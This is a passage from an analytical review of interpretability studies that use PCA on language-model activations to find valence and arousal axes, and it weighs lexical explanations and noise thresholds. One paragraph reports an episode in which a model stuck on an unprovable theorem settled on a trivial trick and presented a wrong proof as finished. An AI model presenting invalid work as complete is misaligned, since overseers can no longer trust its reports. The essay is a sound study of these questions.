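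A reanalysis of a well-known benchmark shows how much this distinction can change a result. GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on 100 school mathematics problems and on 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and reported that the models did worse on the variants. The variants make 5,000 questions, but they come from only 100 problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that treats the problems as a sample and lets each have its own difficulty. Only eight models still showed a significant change. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and once they allowed for this, half of the remaining effects lost their significance. GSM-Symbolic was meant to vary only the surface of the problems but changed the arithmetic too, much as Usman meant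 to vary the tone but changed the instructions too. The reanalysis could estimate how much problems vary because it had 100 of them, whereas no statistical method can estimate how much messages vary from one message per tone.

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) also uses few conditions. It starts with one short story for each of nine emotion classes, uses a language model to paraphrase each story 50 times, and takes PC1 of the nine averages as the valence axis. Paraphrases of a story keep its plot, so the 450 texts contain only nine plots. Unlike Usman, the paper compares the axis with an outside measure of valence, and the correlation was above 0.85 in seven of 14 models. For nine unrelated conditions, the standard deviation of a chance correlation is 0.35, so this is respectable evidence from any one model. But all the models were tested on the same nine stories,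 so any peculiarity of the joy story besides joy would be present for all of them.

A better design spreads each emotion over several kinds of content. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) does this with short scenes that contain no emotion words, setting each emotion in three domains. Grief, for example, appears as a bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. The bereavement scenes for grief should resemble bereavement scenes for other emotions if the model mainly represents topics, but grief scenes about a ruined career if it represents grief. The equivalent in Usman's setting would be to write some pressure messages that permit shortcuts and some that forbid them, and to do the same for curiosity.

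Leaving out emotion words also matters because, according to *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), the texts researchers commonly use to study emotion in language models contain words that signal the target emotion, so a model could tell the emotions apart by vocabulary alone. The same paper reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of six models separated emotional from neutral texts perfectly even without such words, so the models evidently detect more than keywords. However, a model could detect that a text is emotional without having a valence axis.

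### Names chosen after the fact

Researchers were naming components after seeing them long before language models existed. *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) describes a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, who has to classify 63 metal boxes and knows nothing about geometry or metals. His staff take 11 measurements of each box. Five of these (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound) determine the other six, such as volume and weight. Swift runs a principal components analysis, keeps three components that account for 90.7% of the variance, and names them compactness, intensity and shortness. The data contain almost no noise, and the components describe them well, but Swift has missed the five dimensions that produced them.

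When Swift keeps four components instead of three, he gets something close to thickness, length and width, plus a mixture of density and cost. A reader who knows about boxes can see that this is the better answer, but Swift had no prior theory to check the two answers against. Armstrong concludes that such an analysis can help to evaluate a theory if the researcher states the theory first, and he warns that hypotheses will otherwise soon multiply out of control.

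A year later Armstrong repeated the exercise with random numbers. In *On the interpretation of factor analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) presented the numbers as ratings of supervisors by 50 employees on 20 traits, attaching the trait names before the analysis. Nine components summarised 71% of the variance, and the two found them easy to name. They called one Sincerity because "sincere" had the largest weight on it, and another Social Leadership because it combined "warm", "active", "enthusiastic" and "ambitious". They then looked at 46 published studies and found that 30 reported no measure of whether their factors were reliable.

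Even if Usman's PC1 explains a large share of the variance, it could be mostly noise, like Sincerity, or a real direction with the wrong name, like compactness.

Preacher and MacCallum (2003) dispute Armstrong's boxes example in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*. They argue that Swift failed because he made poor choices, including an arbitrary rule for how many components to keep and the use of PCA where he needed factor analysis, and they show that careful choices can give clear and meaningful results. Factor analysis separates the variance that the measurements share from the variance peculiar to each one, including error. PCA mixes the two, which in their view makes its components problematic to interpret. Their defence therefore gives little support to the studies of emotion axes, which use PCA and interpret its components. The objection to PCA applies less to the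 large studies, whose averages contain little random error, than to Usman's, whose averages contain more.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have started to make similar complaints about their own field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond, because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. To run an equivalent test on a language model, the interpretability researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and correlated every principal component at every layer with whether the review was positive. Some components passed the usual 5% significance threshold even though the network had learned nothing. The researchers left out the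 correction on purpose, and they don't expect these correlations to survive one.

Trying out names on a component is also a form of multiple testing, and it is harder to correct for because nobody records the names that did not fit. Usman made fewer choices than he could have, because he used the first component and the layer at which all seven vectors peaked instead of searching layers and components for the best match. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses, not test them. By that standard Usman did nothing wrong, but it would be a mistake to cite his map as independent confirmation of the valence axis in Claude.

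Armstrong and Soelberg recommend three safeguards: analyse random halves of the data separately, state the expected structure in advance, and compare the results with simulated random data. The first is weak for a study like Usman's. Both halves of his 20 conversations per tone would contain the same message, so an axis that reflects the wording would reappear in each half. He could easily have written down his groups before extracting any activations, which would have reduced the 966 possible groupings to one. He could then have shuffled the labels among the seven tones to see how often random labels did as well. There are 210 ways to split seven tones into two against three with two left out, so the lowest possible p-value would have been 1/210, or about 0.005. Shuffling doesn't help once the researcher has chosen the labels to fit the data.

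### Emotions or situations

Even if the grouping were fixed in advance, it would still be unclear what the tones have in common. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises this problem for the large studies too. A model may represent its situation, along dimensions such as how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching and whether its actions can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so averages over stories about desperation will pick out whatever the model represents about running out of options. A researcher who extracts vectors only from texts labelled by emotion will find directions that match emotions whether the model represents emotions or situations.

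Peiris bases the argument on Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model than the one with the 171 emotions. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Activity along the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented its final proof, which was wrong. Because the model had achieved nothing, Peiris thinks this pattern makes more sense if the vectors track the situation of someone presenting finished work than if they track emotions. The episode is weaker evidence than Peiris suggests, since a person who wrongly believes a proof is correct will also feel satisfied. Peiris reports no new experiments and considers the question open until other features of the model are examined during the same episodes.

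Emotions are especially hard to separate from situations in Usman's study because several of its conditions are situations. Urgency, pressure and threat happen to someone and then cause emotions. A PC1 that separates them from encouragement and curiosity might reflect how unpleasant they are or how much they narrow the model's options, and the two vary together across the seven tones. But the situational reading has the same weakness as the emotional one, because "narrowing options" is also a label that fits the order of the conditions after someone has seen it. It too would have to be predicted in advance to count as a finding.

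## The case that the axes belong to language

An axis can appear in every model and every new set of stories and still describe only how words and texts about emotion relate to one another. Unpleasant words tend to appear near other unpleasant words, so a program that only recorded which words occur together might also put fear close to dread and far from joy. A model could therefore show the same geometry without organising emotions in any special way.

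This reading has a lexical version and a conceptual one. In the lexical version, the words in the stories are enough to produce the geometry, and the model's layers add little. In the conceptual version, the model has learned much more than vocabulary, but what it has learned is how people think and write about emotion. *The Concept Is Not the State*, an essay on the Claude study, argues for the conceptual version. It draws on Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory that emotion categories are concepts people inherit from their culture, and concludes that any system trained on human writing would reproduce the structure of those concepts. According to the essay, the axes are better supported than the clusters, because when experimenters stop supplying emotion labels to participants, agreement on separate emotions fades but broad differences in valence and arousal remain. Researchers who start with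 171 labels may therefore be recovering their own taxonomy.

The conceptual version is hard to refute and less disputed than the essay suggests. Sofroniew and colleagues also describe their vectors as representations of emotion concepts learned from human writing, and say these do not imply any feeling. The lexical version is a bolder claim, and researchers can test it by removing the layers.

### Osgood's three dimensions

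In the 1950s Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate things on scales between opposites, such as dirty to clean or big to small, a method they called the semantic differential. In 1957 they reported that three factors accounted for much of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* matches these to valence, dominance and arousal.

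Hollis and Westbury (2016) recount in *The principals of meaning* that Osgood's team found the three factors beyond emotion words, in ratings of paintings, sculptures and sonar signals. If almost anything can vary from good to bad and from passive to active, finding the same two axes among emotion words reveals little about emotion in particular. But people rated even the sonar signals on scales made of adjectives, so the structure could still have come from language. Osgood's team also found that the factors can merge in political judgements, where the concepts people rated as good tended to be the ones they rated as active and potent.

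*Principal Semantic Components of Language and the Measurement of Meaning* maps general English vocabulary using lists of synonyms and antonyms instead of human ratings. The first component of the map runs from bad to good and the second from calming to exciting. "Serenity", for example, scores +0.59 on the first and −1.08 on the second. This is the best evidence that arousal could come from relations between words alone. But antonym lists explicitly identify which words are opposites, and words for objects, such as "chair", rarely have antonyms. Such a map probably gives extra weight to the words for which evaluation and activity matter most.

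### Word vectors without a transformer

A static word embedding is a list of numbers that stays the same wherever the word appears. Google's skip-gram model learns these lists by predicting the words that surround each word in a large body of text. Hollis and Westbury took the model's 300 numbers for each of 12,344 English words, ran a PCA on them, and compared the components with human ratings and other properties of the words. They named a component after a property only if each was the other's best match.

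Under this rule PC1 was word frequency (r = 0.42), PC2 concreteness (0.64), PC4 specificity of meaning (0.43), PC5 valence (0.50) and PC7 dominance (0.38). No component qualified as arousal, whose highest correlation with any of the first eight was 0.27, with the concreteness component. Even with a strict rule, the names are open to some doubt. PC1 has "implement" and "evaluate" at one end and "cherub" and "hussy" at the other, which Hollis and Westbury thought looked more like a contrast between acting and being acted on.

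The choice of words may be enough to explain why valence ranks fifth here and first in the emotion studies. The general vocabulary includes words like "rotor", "mango" and "policeman", which differ in many ways unrelated to pleasantness. A list of 171 emotions has no words for concrete objects, so fewer other differences can outrank valence.

Arousal can be recovered from word vectors even though it is not one of the directions in which they vary most. *Predicting Lexical Norms* reviews studies that estimate a word's rating from the ratings of the words closest to it, and reports considerable success for arousal as well as valence.

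Plisiecki and Sobieszek (2024), in *Emotion topology*, used a procedure close to the Claude study's, but without a transformer. They took 58,000 Reddit comments that human readers had labelled with emotions and joined all the comments with the same label into one document. They used an older algorithm, Doc2Vec, to learn one vector per document, then ran a PCA on these emotion vectors. PC1 has joy, gratitude and love at one end and disgust, fear and grief at the other. PC2 has surprise, anger and excitement opposite caring, sadness and relief, which looks like arousal.

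Plisiecki and Sobieszek checked the names by projecting 364 individual words onto the components and comparing the results with human norms. PC1 correlated with valence at 0.31. PC2 correlated with arousal at −0.13, which they report as not significant (p = 0.14). For 364 words the p-value should be nearer 0.01, but a significant result would not have supported the arousal label, because words on the "excited" side of PC2 had slightly lower arousal ratings. They point out that single words carry less information than the long documents, so this is a weak check. Their study shows that a valence axis can be found without a transformer, but the arousal label remains post hoc.

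Arousal also seems to vary more than valence between languages. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) fitted valence and arousal directions separately for English, Polish and French words. The valence directions largely agreed. The arousal directions differed more, and arousal appeared to be more closely linked to bodily threat in Polish, outside stimulation in English and personal relationships in French. The paper cautions that these differences could come from the text collections. If they come from the languages themselves, a model's arousal axis should shift with the language of the stories.

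### The embedding table of a language model

Language models also have static embeddings, the input embeddings that represent tokens before any layer runs. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) repeated Osgood's exercise on these embeddings in three Gemma 3 models. They defined 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, each as the average difference between the embeddings of ten pairs of antonyms. They then measured where 301 everyday words fall on each scale. These positions correlated with human ratings of the words at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

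In a PCA of the 28 scales, the first three components explain 40% to 55% of the variance. They would explain about 11% if the scales were unrelated. The first component is evaluation in all three models. The second looks more like vibrancy than potency, with bland and blank at one end and savoury and colourful at the other. The third resembles activity, and the excited-calm and fast-slow scales load heavily on it.

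So an arousal-like component exists in the embedding table, among words that mostly do not name emotions. This does not necessarily contradict Hollis and Westbury, because the two analyses began from different data. Hollis and Westbury analysed all 300 coordinates of their vectors, while Kozlowski and colleagues analysed only what 28 scales could measure, and one of those scales ran from excited to calm. Kozlowski and colleagues' result shows that people's judgements and the embeddings link these scales in similar ways (the two tables of correlations between scales agree at 0.82), but it does not show that evaluation and activity are the main directions in the embedding table as a whole.

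Kozlowski and colleagues also changed the embeddings. When they moved "winter" toward "beautiful" and asked the model about winter, it also became more likely to call winter kind. These side effects were larger when the cosine similarity between the two scales was higher. Structure that belongs to word meanings can therefore influence what a model writes, so a steering effect alone is not evidence against the view that the axes belong to language.

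### The same stories with no layer run

Only the original stories can show whether the 171-emotion result needs the layers. Hollowell looked up Gemma 2 27B's input embeddings for every token in his stories, then averaged and cleaned them as he had the layer 31 activations in his replication, except that he used the embeddings of neutral texts to recompute which directions to delete. This procedure ignores word order, so "She was not afraid, she was thrilled" and "she was not thrilled, she was afraid" have the same average.

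| | Input embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 and human valence (r) | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| PC2 and human arousal (r) | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance share of PC1 | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Variance share of PC2 | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The table of cosines among all 171 emotions has a similarity of 0.88 to the table at layer 31. The ten families of emotions are also largely present. Their agreement with the families at layer 31 is 0.48, about the same as the agreement between the two least similar clustering runs at that layer (0.47), though below the average of 0.69 across runs.

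The lexical version is right about a lot. Most of the neighbours, much of the family structure and part of the valence axis come from the average vocabulary of the stories. Hollowell counts the close match between Gemma's and Claude's shares of variance for PC1 among his clearest replications, but a bag of words gets within four percentage points of Claude's figure. A matching share is therefore weak evidence that two models compute anything similar.

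The concession has limits even for valence. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for 23% of the variation in the ratings and 0.72 accounts for 52%, so the layers more than double the share explained. With only 45 rated emotions, the increase in correlation is about 1.8 standard errors if the two correlations are treated as coming from separate samples. Both correlations use the same emotions, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller.

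Arousal looks like the clear exception, but Hollowell goes too far in concluding that "the network has to build arousal for itself". He bases this on a rise in arousal's correlation from 0.18, which chance could easily produce with 45 emotions, to 0.67, which it could not. Without the deletion of neutral directions, valence rises from 0.38 to 0.68 and arousal from 0.28 to 0.62. The layers then improve the two axes by almost the same amount, so arousal's special position depends on the cleaning step. He also looks for arousal only on PC2. The embeddings may contain it in a mixture of later components, as other static embeddings do, in which case the layers would strengthen arousal and move it to second place without creating it. Fitting arousal ratings to all the components of the embedding vectors, and checking the fit on held-out emotions, would show whether the embeddings already contain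 arousal.

The baseline also depends on the model. Gemma learned its embedding table together with its layers while training to predict text, so the table may already hold what the layers need to represent emotion. Hollowell suggests repeating the test with another model's embeddings, such as Kimi's, which would show whether Gemma's table is unusual. Skip-gram vectors would be a stricter comparison because they are learned without a transformer.

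### Psychology's version of the problem

Psychologists have had this argument about how people rate one another. When raters describe others from memory, they tend to rate the people they call warm as friendly too. The usual explanation was that warm people really do behave in a friendly way. Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder instead proposed the systematic distortion hypothesis, which holds that raters fill in what they cannot remember based on which words are similar in meaning.

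To test whether the structure of personality ratings comes from language, Shweder and D'Andrade compared three tables for the same categories of behaviour: how often the behaviours occurred together in on-the-spot records, how strongly later ratings from memory correlated, and how similar people judged the words to be. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, summarise the results from seven studies. The ratings from memory correlated with the word similarities at an average of 0.75. The recorded behaviour correlated at only 0.26 with the word similarities and about 0.25 with the ratings from memory. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that the structure comes mostly from language.

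Romer and Revelle reply that the way observers recorded behaviour hid its structure. Observers usually ticked the one category that fitted best and left the others at zero. Suppose an observer watches eight acts, each typical of one of eight traits arranged in a circle. Ticking only the best-fitting trait makes every pair of traits correlate at −0.14, even close neighbours such as dominant and extraverted. If the observer instead scores each act on all eight traits, from 2 for the best fit to −2 for the opposite, neighbours correlate at 0.67 and opposites at −1.

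In Romer and Revelle's experiment, when observers scored behaviour on every category at once, their immediate records already followed the word meanings, which fully explained why the later ratings did too. When observers simply ticked categories, the apparent distortion came back. Romer and Revelle argue that nobody can label behaviour without using what the labels mean, so meaning affects observation as well as memory. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, argue that similarity of meaning affects trait adjectives but not verbs for specific behaviour.

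Hollowell's 0.88 between the embeddings and layer 31 is comparable to the 0.75 between ratings and word similarities, so Romer and Revelle's reply applies to it too. Words can be similar because the things they describe are similar, so the close match does not show that the geometry is only verbal. Semin and Greenslade's point, however, supports the case that the axes belong to language, because the 171 conditions are nearly all adjectives, such as "afraid" and "hopeful", the kind of word for which they expect meaning to intrude most. The model studies mostly lack a counterpart to the record of behaviour, such as a table of which emotion vectors are active together in situations that nobody has described in emotional terms.

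### Emotion, or meaning in general

We can help separate the readings by asking whether the axes are specific to emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the same method would extract many other concepts, and that they do not mean to give emotions "unique status". If stories about 171 occupations or kinds of weather also varied mainly from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to excited, the axes would belong to meaning in general, as Osgood's work suggests. They could still be real directions that the model uses, but they would not be evidence of an organisation specific to emotion.

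The other way is to remove the emotional vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 short messages to the model, each meant to evoke an emotion without naming it, and the matching vector was generally the most active. For example, a message about an eviction notice activated "desperate". Several of the messages still contain emotional wording, including "I want to scream" and "I feel terrible", so averaged word embeddings might do fairly well on them too. The Tylenol messages, which differ only in the dose, avoid this problem but test single vectors, not the plane of valence and arousal.

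Hollowell's evidence from ordinary documents is mixed. Among the documents that activated an emotion vector most strongly, 148 contained the emotion's own name, and the activity peaked on that name in only nine of them (6%). This suggests the vectors don't simply detect a word. But the documents average about 1,150 tokens, so a peak at a random position would land on a word that occurs once less than 0.1% of the time. The activity therefore peaks on the name far more often than chance would predict, though it usually peaks on other tokens.

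A sharper comparison would test both the embedding baseline and the later layers on scenes described without emotional vocabulary. If averaged embeddings placed the scenes on the two axes as accurately as the later layers did, the lexical version would be right. If only the later layers placed them correctly, the lexical version would be wrong, and the axes would depend on what the model infers from a description. The conceptual version would be compatible with either result, because the model would have learned from other texts how people react to such scenes.

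## Can noise alone produce the leading components?

PCA returns a first component (PC1) for any set of vectors, even if they contain only sampling error. Sceptics of the small studies suspect that some published axes come from this error alone. Random matrix theory gives the size of PC1 in pure noise and the strength a real axis needs before PC1 points toward it. Both depend on the number of conditions n, the number of coordinates p, and the error left after averaging m texts per condition.

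*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) lists three problems that arise when the number of variables, p, is large compared with the number of samples, n. Equal variances are estimated as unequal (eigenvalue spreading), the leading variances are overestimated (eigenvalue bias), and the estimated components point in the wrong directions (eigenvector inconsistency). These names come from Johnstone and Paul.

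### Unequal components from pure noise

Suppose each of n vectors consists of p independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Every direction then has a true variance of 1, so no direction deserves to come first. The variances that PCA reports are unequal all the same, and the Marchenko-Pastur law of 1967 describes how unequal. Bhattacharyya, Chattopadhyay and Basu (2024), in *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics*, state it for n and p that both grow while their ratio γ = p/n approaches a constant. The nonzero eigenvalues then fill the interval from b₋ = (1 − √γ)² to b₊ = (1 + √γ)², with density

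f(x) = √((b₊ − x)(x − b₋)) / (2πγx).

When p is larger than n, all the other eigenvalues are zero. The law holds for almost any distribution of the random numbers, as long as they are independent and extreme values are not too common.

Hollowell's study of Gemma has p = 4,608 and n = 171, so γ is about 26.9 and √γ about 5.2. In pure noise of that size, the nonzero eigenvalues would run from 17.6 to 38.3, although every true variance is 1. The total variance is 4,608, so PC1 would explain 0.83% of it, compared with an average of 0.6% across the components with nonzero eigenvalues.

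That inequality is small, and it shrinks further as p grows relative to n. Jung and Marron (2009) explain why geometrically in *PCA Consistency in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Context*. In p dimensions, a noise vector has length close to √p, and any two are close to √(2p) apart. The points therefore lie near the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle for three points, a tetrahedron for four), which is equally wide in all the directions it spans. So when p is much larger than n, the components of pure noise have nearly equal variance shares, and which one comes first is arbitrary.

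Hollowell's first three components account for 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. Even the third component's share is about 14 times what PC1 would have in pure noise. If the noise resembles this simple kind, all three components reflect real differences between the averages.

### The detection threshold

A component can contain some signal and still point in the wrong direction. The standard way to study this is the spiked model, in which the noise has variance 1 in every direction and the conditions also differ along one true axis with variance θ, so θ is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance along that axis.

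One might expect PC1 to lean toward the true axis at least slightly, however small θ is. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that if θ is no larger than √γ, PC1 ends up nearly at right angles to the axis, and its eigenvalue is the same (1 + √γ)² that pure noise would give. The value √γ is the detection threshold. For signals above it, Shen, Shen and Marron (2012), in *A General Framework for Consistency of Principal Component Analysis*, quote a formula for the angle between PC1 and the true axis, which in the present notation is

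cos² = (1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ).

Bhattacharyya and colleagues illustrate the threshold with p = 50 and n = 200, so that √γ = 0.5. They simulate data with two true axes, at θ = 1.5 and θ = 0.5. The first has a true variance of 2.5 and a sample variance of about 2.9, and by the formula its cosine with the component that PCA returns is 0.87. The second has a true variance of 1.5 and a sample variance of 2.25, which is exactly the upper edge for pure noise, and the direction PCA returns for it is useless as an estimate of the true axis.

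*A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives an equivalent formula (its text calls the result the cosine, but it is the cosine squared) and concludes that PCA recovers the true direction fully only if p/n shrinks to zero. This conclusion applies to a signal of fixed strength. In every study of emotion axes, p is far larger than n, but averaging more texts per condition reduces the noise without changing the signal, so θ rises in proportion to m.

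### What averaging does

Suppose that in single texts the variance between emotions along a true axis is half the noise variance in any one direction, so θ = 0.5. This signal would be very weak, about 0.01% of the variance of a single text in Gemma's 4,608 dimensions. Averaging m texts multiplies θ by m, and the threshold for θ with 171 emotions is 5.2.

| Texts per emotion | θ after averaging | Cosine of PC1 with the true axis | Angle |
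|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 90° |
| 11 | 5.5 | 0.14 | 82° |
| 20 | 10 | 0.44 | 64° |
| 100 | 50 | 0.80 | 37° |
| 1,200 | 600 | 0.98 | 12° |

With nine texts, PCA cannot detect the axis. With 1,200, PC1 is within 12 degrees of it. As a quick check on that angle, *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2013) shows that when p is far above n and the signal is strong, the cosine approaches 1/√(1 + c), where c = p/(n(1 + θ)). With 1,200 texts, c is 0.045 and the cosine is again 0.98.

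PC1 falls on a cone around the true axis, so the size of its error is predictable but the direction is random. Two studies with independent errors will therefore miss the axis in unrelated directions, and the cosine between their first components will be about the square of the value in the table. That cosine is 0.96 for 1,200 texts and 0.20 for 20. An analyst can also work backward, splitting the texts in two and estimating the error from the cosine between the halves' first components.

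These results rule out leftover error as the source of PC1 in the 171-emotion studies of Claude and Gemma. With 1,200 texts per emotion, a signal would go undetected only if it were below 0.0043 in single texts, and the leading components explain far more variance than noise of this kind could. The argument also applies to PC2, although whether PC2 and PC3 can rotate into each other is a separate question. It is weaker for the study by van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, which used nine stories for each of the same 171 emotions. At Gemma's width, nine stories are enough only if the signal in a single story is above 0.58.

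The argument rests on two assumptions about the noise. The first is that errors in different texts are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of each text's noise variance is common to all the texts about one emotion, perhaps because the story writer often sets stories about grief in kitchens. Averaging does not reduce that shared part, so 1,200 texts reduce the noise only as much as about 92 independent ones would. In the example, θ would fall from 600 to 46 and the cosine from 0.98 to 0.79. The axis would still be visible, but more stories from the same writer would hardly improve the estimate.

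The second assumption is that the noise is isotropic, or equally strong in every direction. In *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, Fan and Wang (2015) relax this assumption and get similar results for unequal noise variances, provided that these stay within fixed bounds and the signal variance is clearly larger. A noise direction with more variance than the signal would violate this condition and become the leading component.

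Noise alone is unlikely to have produced the leading components in the large studies. Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell both delete the neutral directions, where such noise would most likely be. More importantly, the components match human ratings, which counts against random error of any shape.

### When there are only a few conditions

The threshold formula is a limit for large n, so it is a poor guide to seven conditions. Jung and Marron study the case where n stays fixed while p grows. They assume that the variance along the true axis grows like p raised to some power α, while the other variances stay moderate. The angle between PC1 and the true axis shrinks to zero if α is above 1 and approaches 90 degrees if α is below 1, because the noise part of each vector has a length of about √p and the signal must grow faster than that to dominate. In either case, every later component is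 nearly 90 degrees from its true counterpart, unless it also has a large variance.

A small sample therefore doesn't prove that a component is noise. Jung and Marron present a dataset of 56 tissue samples with measurements of 2,530 genes, in which the first three components clearly separate three types of lung tissue and a set of colon cancer metastases. The differences between the tissues are strong enough to show up in these components even though there are far more genes than samples.

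Emotion axes probably belong on the border between the two cases. If a wider model has more coordinates and each one carries a similar amount of the signal, the variance along the axis grows in proportion to p, and α is exactly 1. On the border, the angle does not settle down to any value. Shen, Shen and Marron report that cos² then behaves like

χ² / (χ² + c),

where c is p divided by the variance along the true axis, and χ² is a chi-squared random number with n degrees of freedom, or n − 1 after centring. The random number reflects how widely the chosen conditions happen to differ along the axis.

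Suppose there are seven conditions, p = 1,024, and the signal is 100 times the noise after averaging (θ = 100). The cosine is then typically about 0.6, but 5% of studies would get less than 0.37 and 5% would get more than 0.74. With ten times as many texts, θ would be 1,000 and the typical cosine about 0.9. Enough texts can therefore make PC1 accurate even with seven conditions, but only as a description of those seven.

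Agreement between datasets can partly make up for a small n. In 14 of the 21 six-emotion datasets in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, PC1 correlates above 0.8 with human valence ratings from at least one of two sets of norms. PC2 reaches that level for arousal in only four. A random ordering of six emotions passes 0.8 in either direction about 6% of the time, so one or two of the 21 datasets would pass by chance, or slightly more because there are two sets of norms. Random error in the vectors can't explain 14 passes for valence, but four for arousal is not much better than chance, especially since the datasets are not independent.

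### A variance share of 59.5%

PC1 explains 59.5% of the variance in Usman's map of seven tones. The natural null model is seven vectors of isotropic noise. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give constants for the largest noise eigenvalue at finite sizes. In simulations they reproduce from Johnstone (2001), the constants work well in the upper tail even for matrices as small as 5 by 5. For seven centred noise vectors with p = 1,024, a plausible width for such a small model, PC1's expected share of the variance is 18.8%, and its share exceeds 19.7% only one time in twenty. The width makes little difference, since the expected share at p = 4,096 is 17.7%.

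Isotropic noise therefore cannot explain PC1's 59.5% of the variance, and it does not explain PC2 either. Once PC1 is removed, isotropic noise would give the next component about 9% of the original variance, but Usman's PC2 has 16.8%.

But activations are far from isotropic. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) describes a few outlier coordinates whose variances are orders of magnitude larger than those of the other coordinates. If the noise is mostly confined to a few directions, seven noise vectors can easily line up along one of them.

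The usual measure of how many directions matter is the participation ratio, a form of effective dimension. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines it as

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₚ²).

It equals p if all the variances are equal and 1 if all the variance lies along one direction. Suppose that a fraction f of the noise variance lies along one direction and the rest is spread thinly over the others. The effective dimension is then about 1/f², and PC1 of n noise vectors has a typical share of

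f + (1 − f)/(n − 1).

The table applies this to seven conditions. Its last column accounts for chance variation in how far apart the seven vectors fall along the dominant direction.

| Effective dimension of the noise | Typical share of PC1 | Chance of 59.5% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | practically none |
| 30 | 32% | below 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 43% | about 3% |
| 7 | 48% | about 11% |
| 4 | 58% | about 39% |

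These figures are rough because they leave out Usman's rescaling of the vectors to length one. They also depend on the shape of the noise. Noise spread equally over exactly ten directions, for example, gives a typical share of about 40%. Still, a large PC1 is not surprising at an effective dimension of ten or below.

The effective dimension is that low in some models but far higher in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older relative of Usman's model, need only one or two components to reach 50% to 90% of the variance, and single activations there reach values around 8,000. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B need hundreds of components at every depth, and their largest activations are only 30 to 40. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that a single layer's additions to Llama's residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800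 of its 4,096 dimensions.

Counting coordinates doesn't help much either. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the participation ratio of two prompt-related subspaces in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that neither ratio rises with model width. None of these measurements gives the effective dimension of the differences between runs with the same tone, at the last token and in the final layer, which is the number that matters for Usman.

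His own results give an indirect hint. Before rescaling, the seven vectors had these lengths:

| Tone | Distance from calm |
|---|---|
| Urgency | 41.0 |
| Approval | 39.2 |
| Curiosity | 34.8 |
| Threat | 27.8 |
| Encouragement | 24.6 |
| Shame | 24.3 |
| Pressure | 24.1 |

The standard deviation of the lengths is 24% of their mean. Isotropic noise in 1,024 dimensions would give lengths that vary by only about 2%, so either the messages really differ in how far they move the model, or the noise has few dimensions. If noise alone caused the variation, its effective dimension would be about seven, and such noise would reach 59.5% about one time in nine. An estimate from seven lengths is weak, but the lengths don't rule out noise as the explanation.

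The lengths make it less likely that PC1 merely ranks the tones by their distance from calm, with the pleasant ones closest. Curiosity is farther from calm than pressure, threat or shame, and encouragement is about as far as shame.

The answer depends on how much the 20 runs within each tone differ. Let T be the average squared distance of a run from the mean of its tone. The difference between two averages of 20 independent runs then has an expected squared length of 2T/20 from noise alone. The average squared length of Usman's seven vectors is about 1,000, so noise would account for all of it if the typical distance √T were about 100. If √T were 30, noise would account for only 9%, and the map would mostly show real differences between the eight messages. Usman reports the lengths but not the spread within tones, so his published figures fit either case. The model is small enough to run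 on a laptop, so anyone could use his code to repeat the 160 conversations and save the individual activations.

The choice of layer also doesn't account for noise. The lengths stay below 2.5 in every layer before the last, where they jump to between 24 and 41. The same jump would occur if all activations became larger at the last layer, which would increase the noise along with the signal. Dividing each length by the spread within tones would show which layer separates the tones best.

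### Null models that fit the data better

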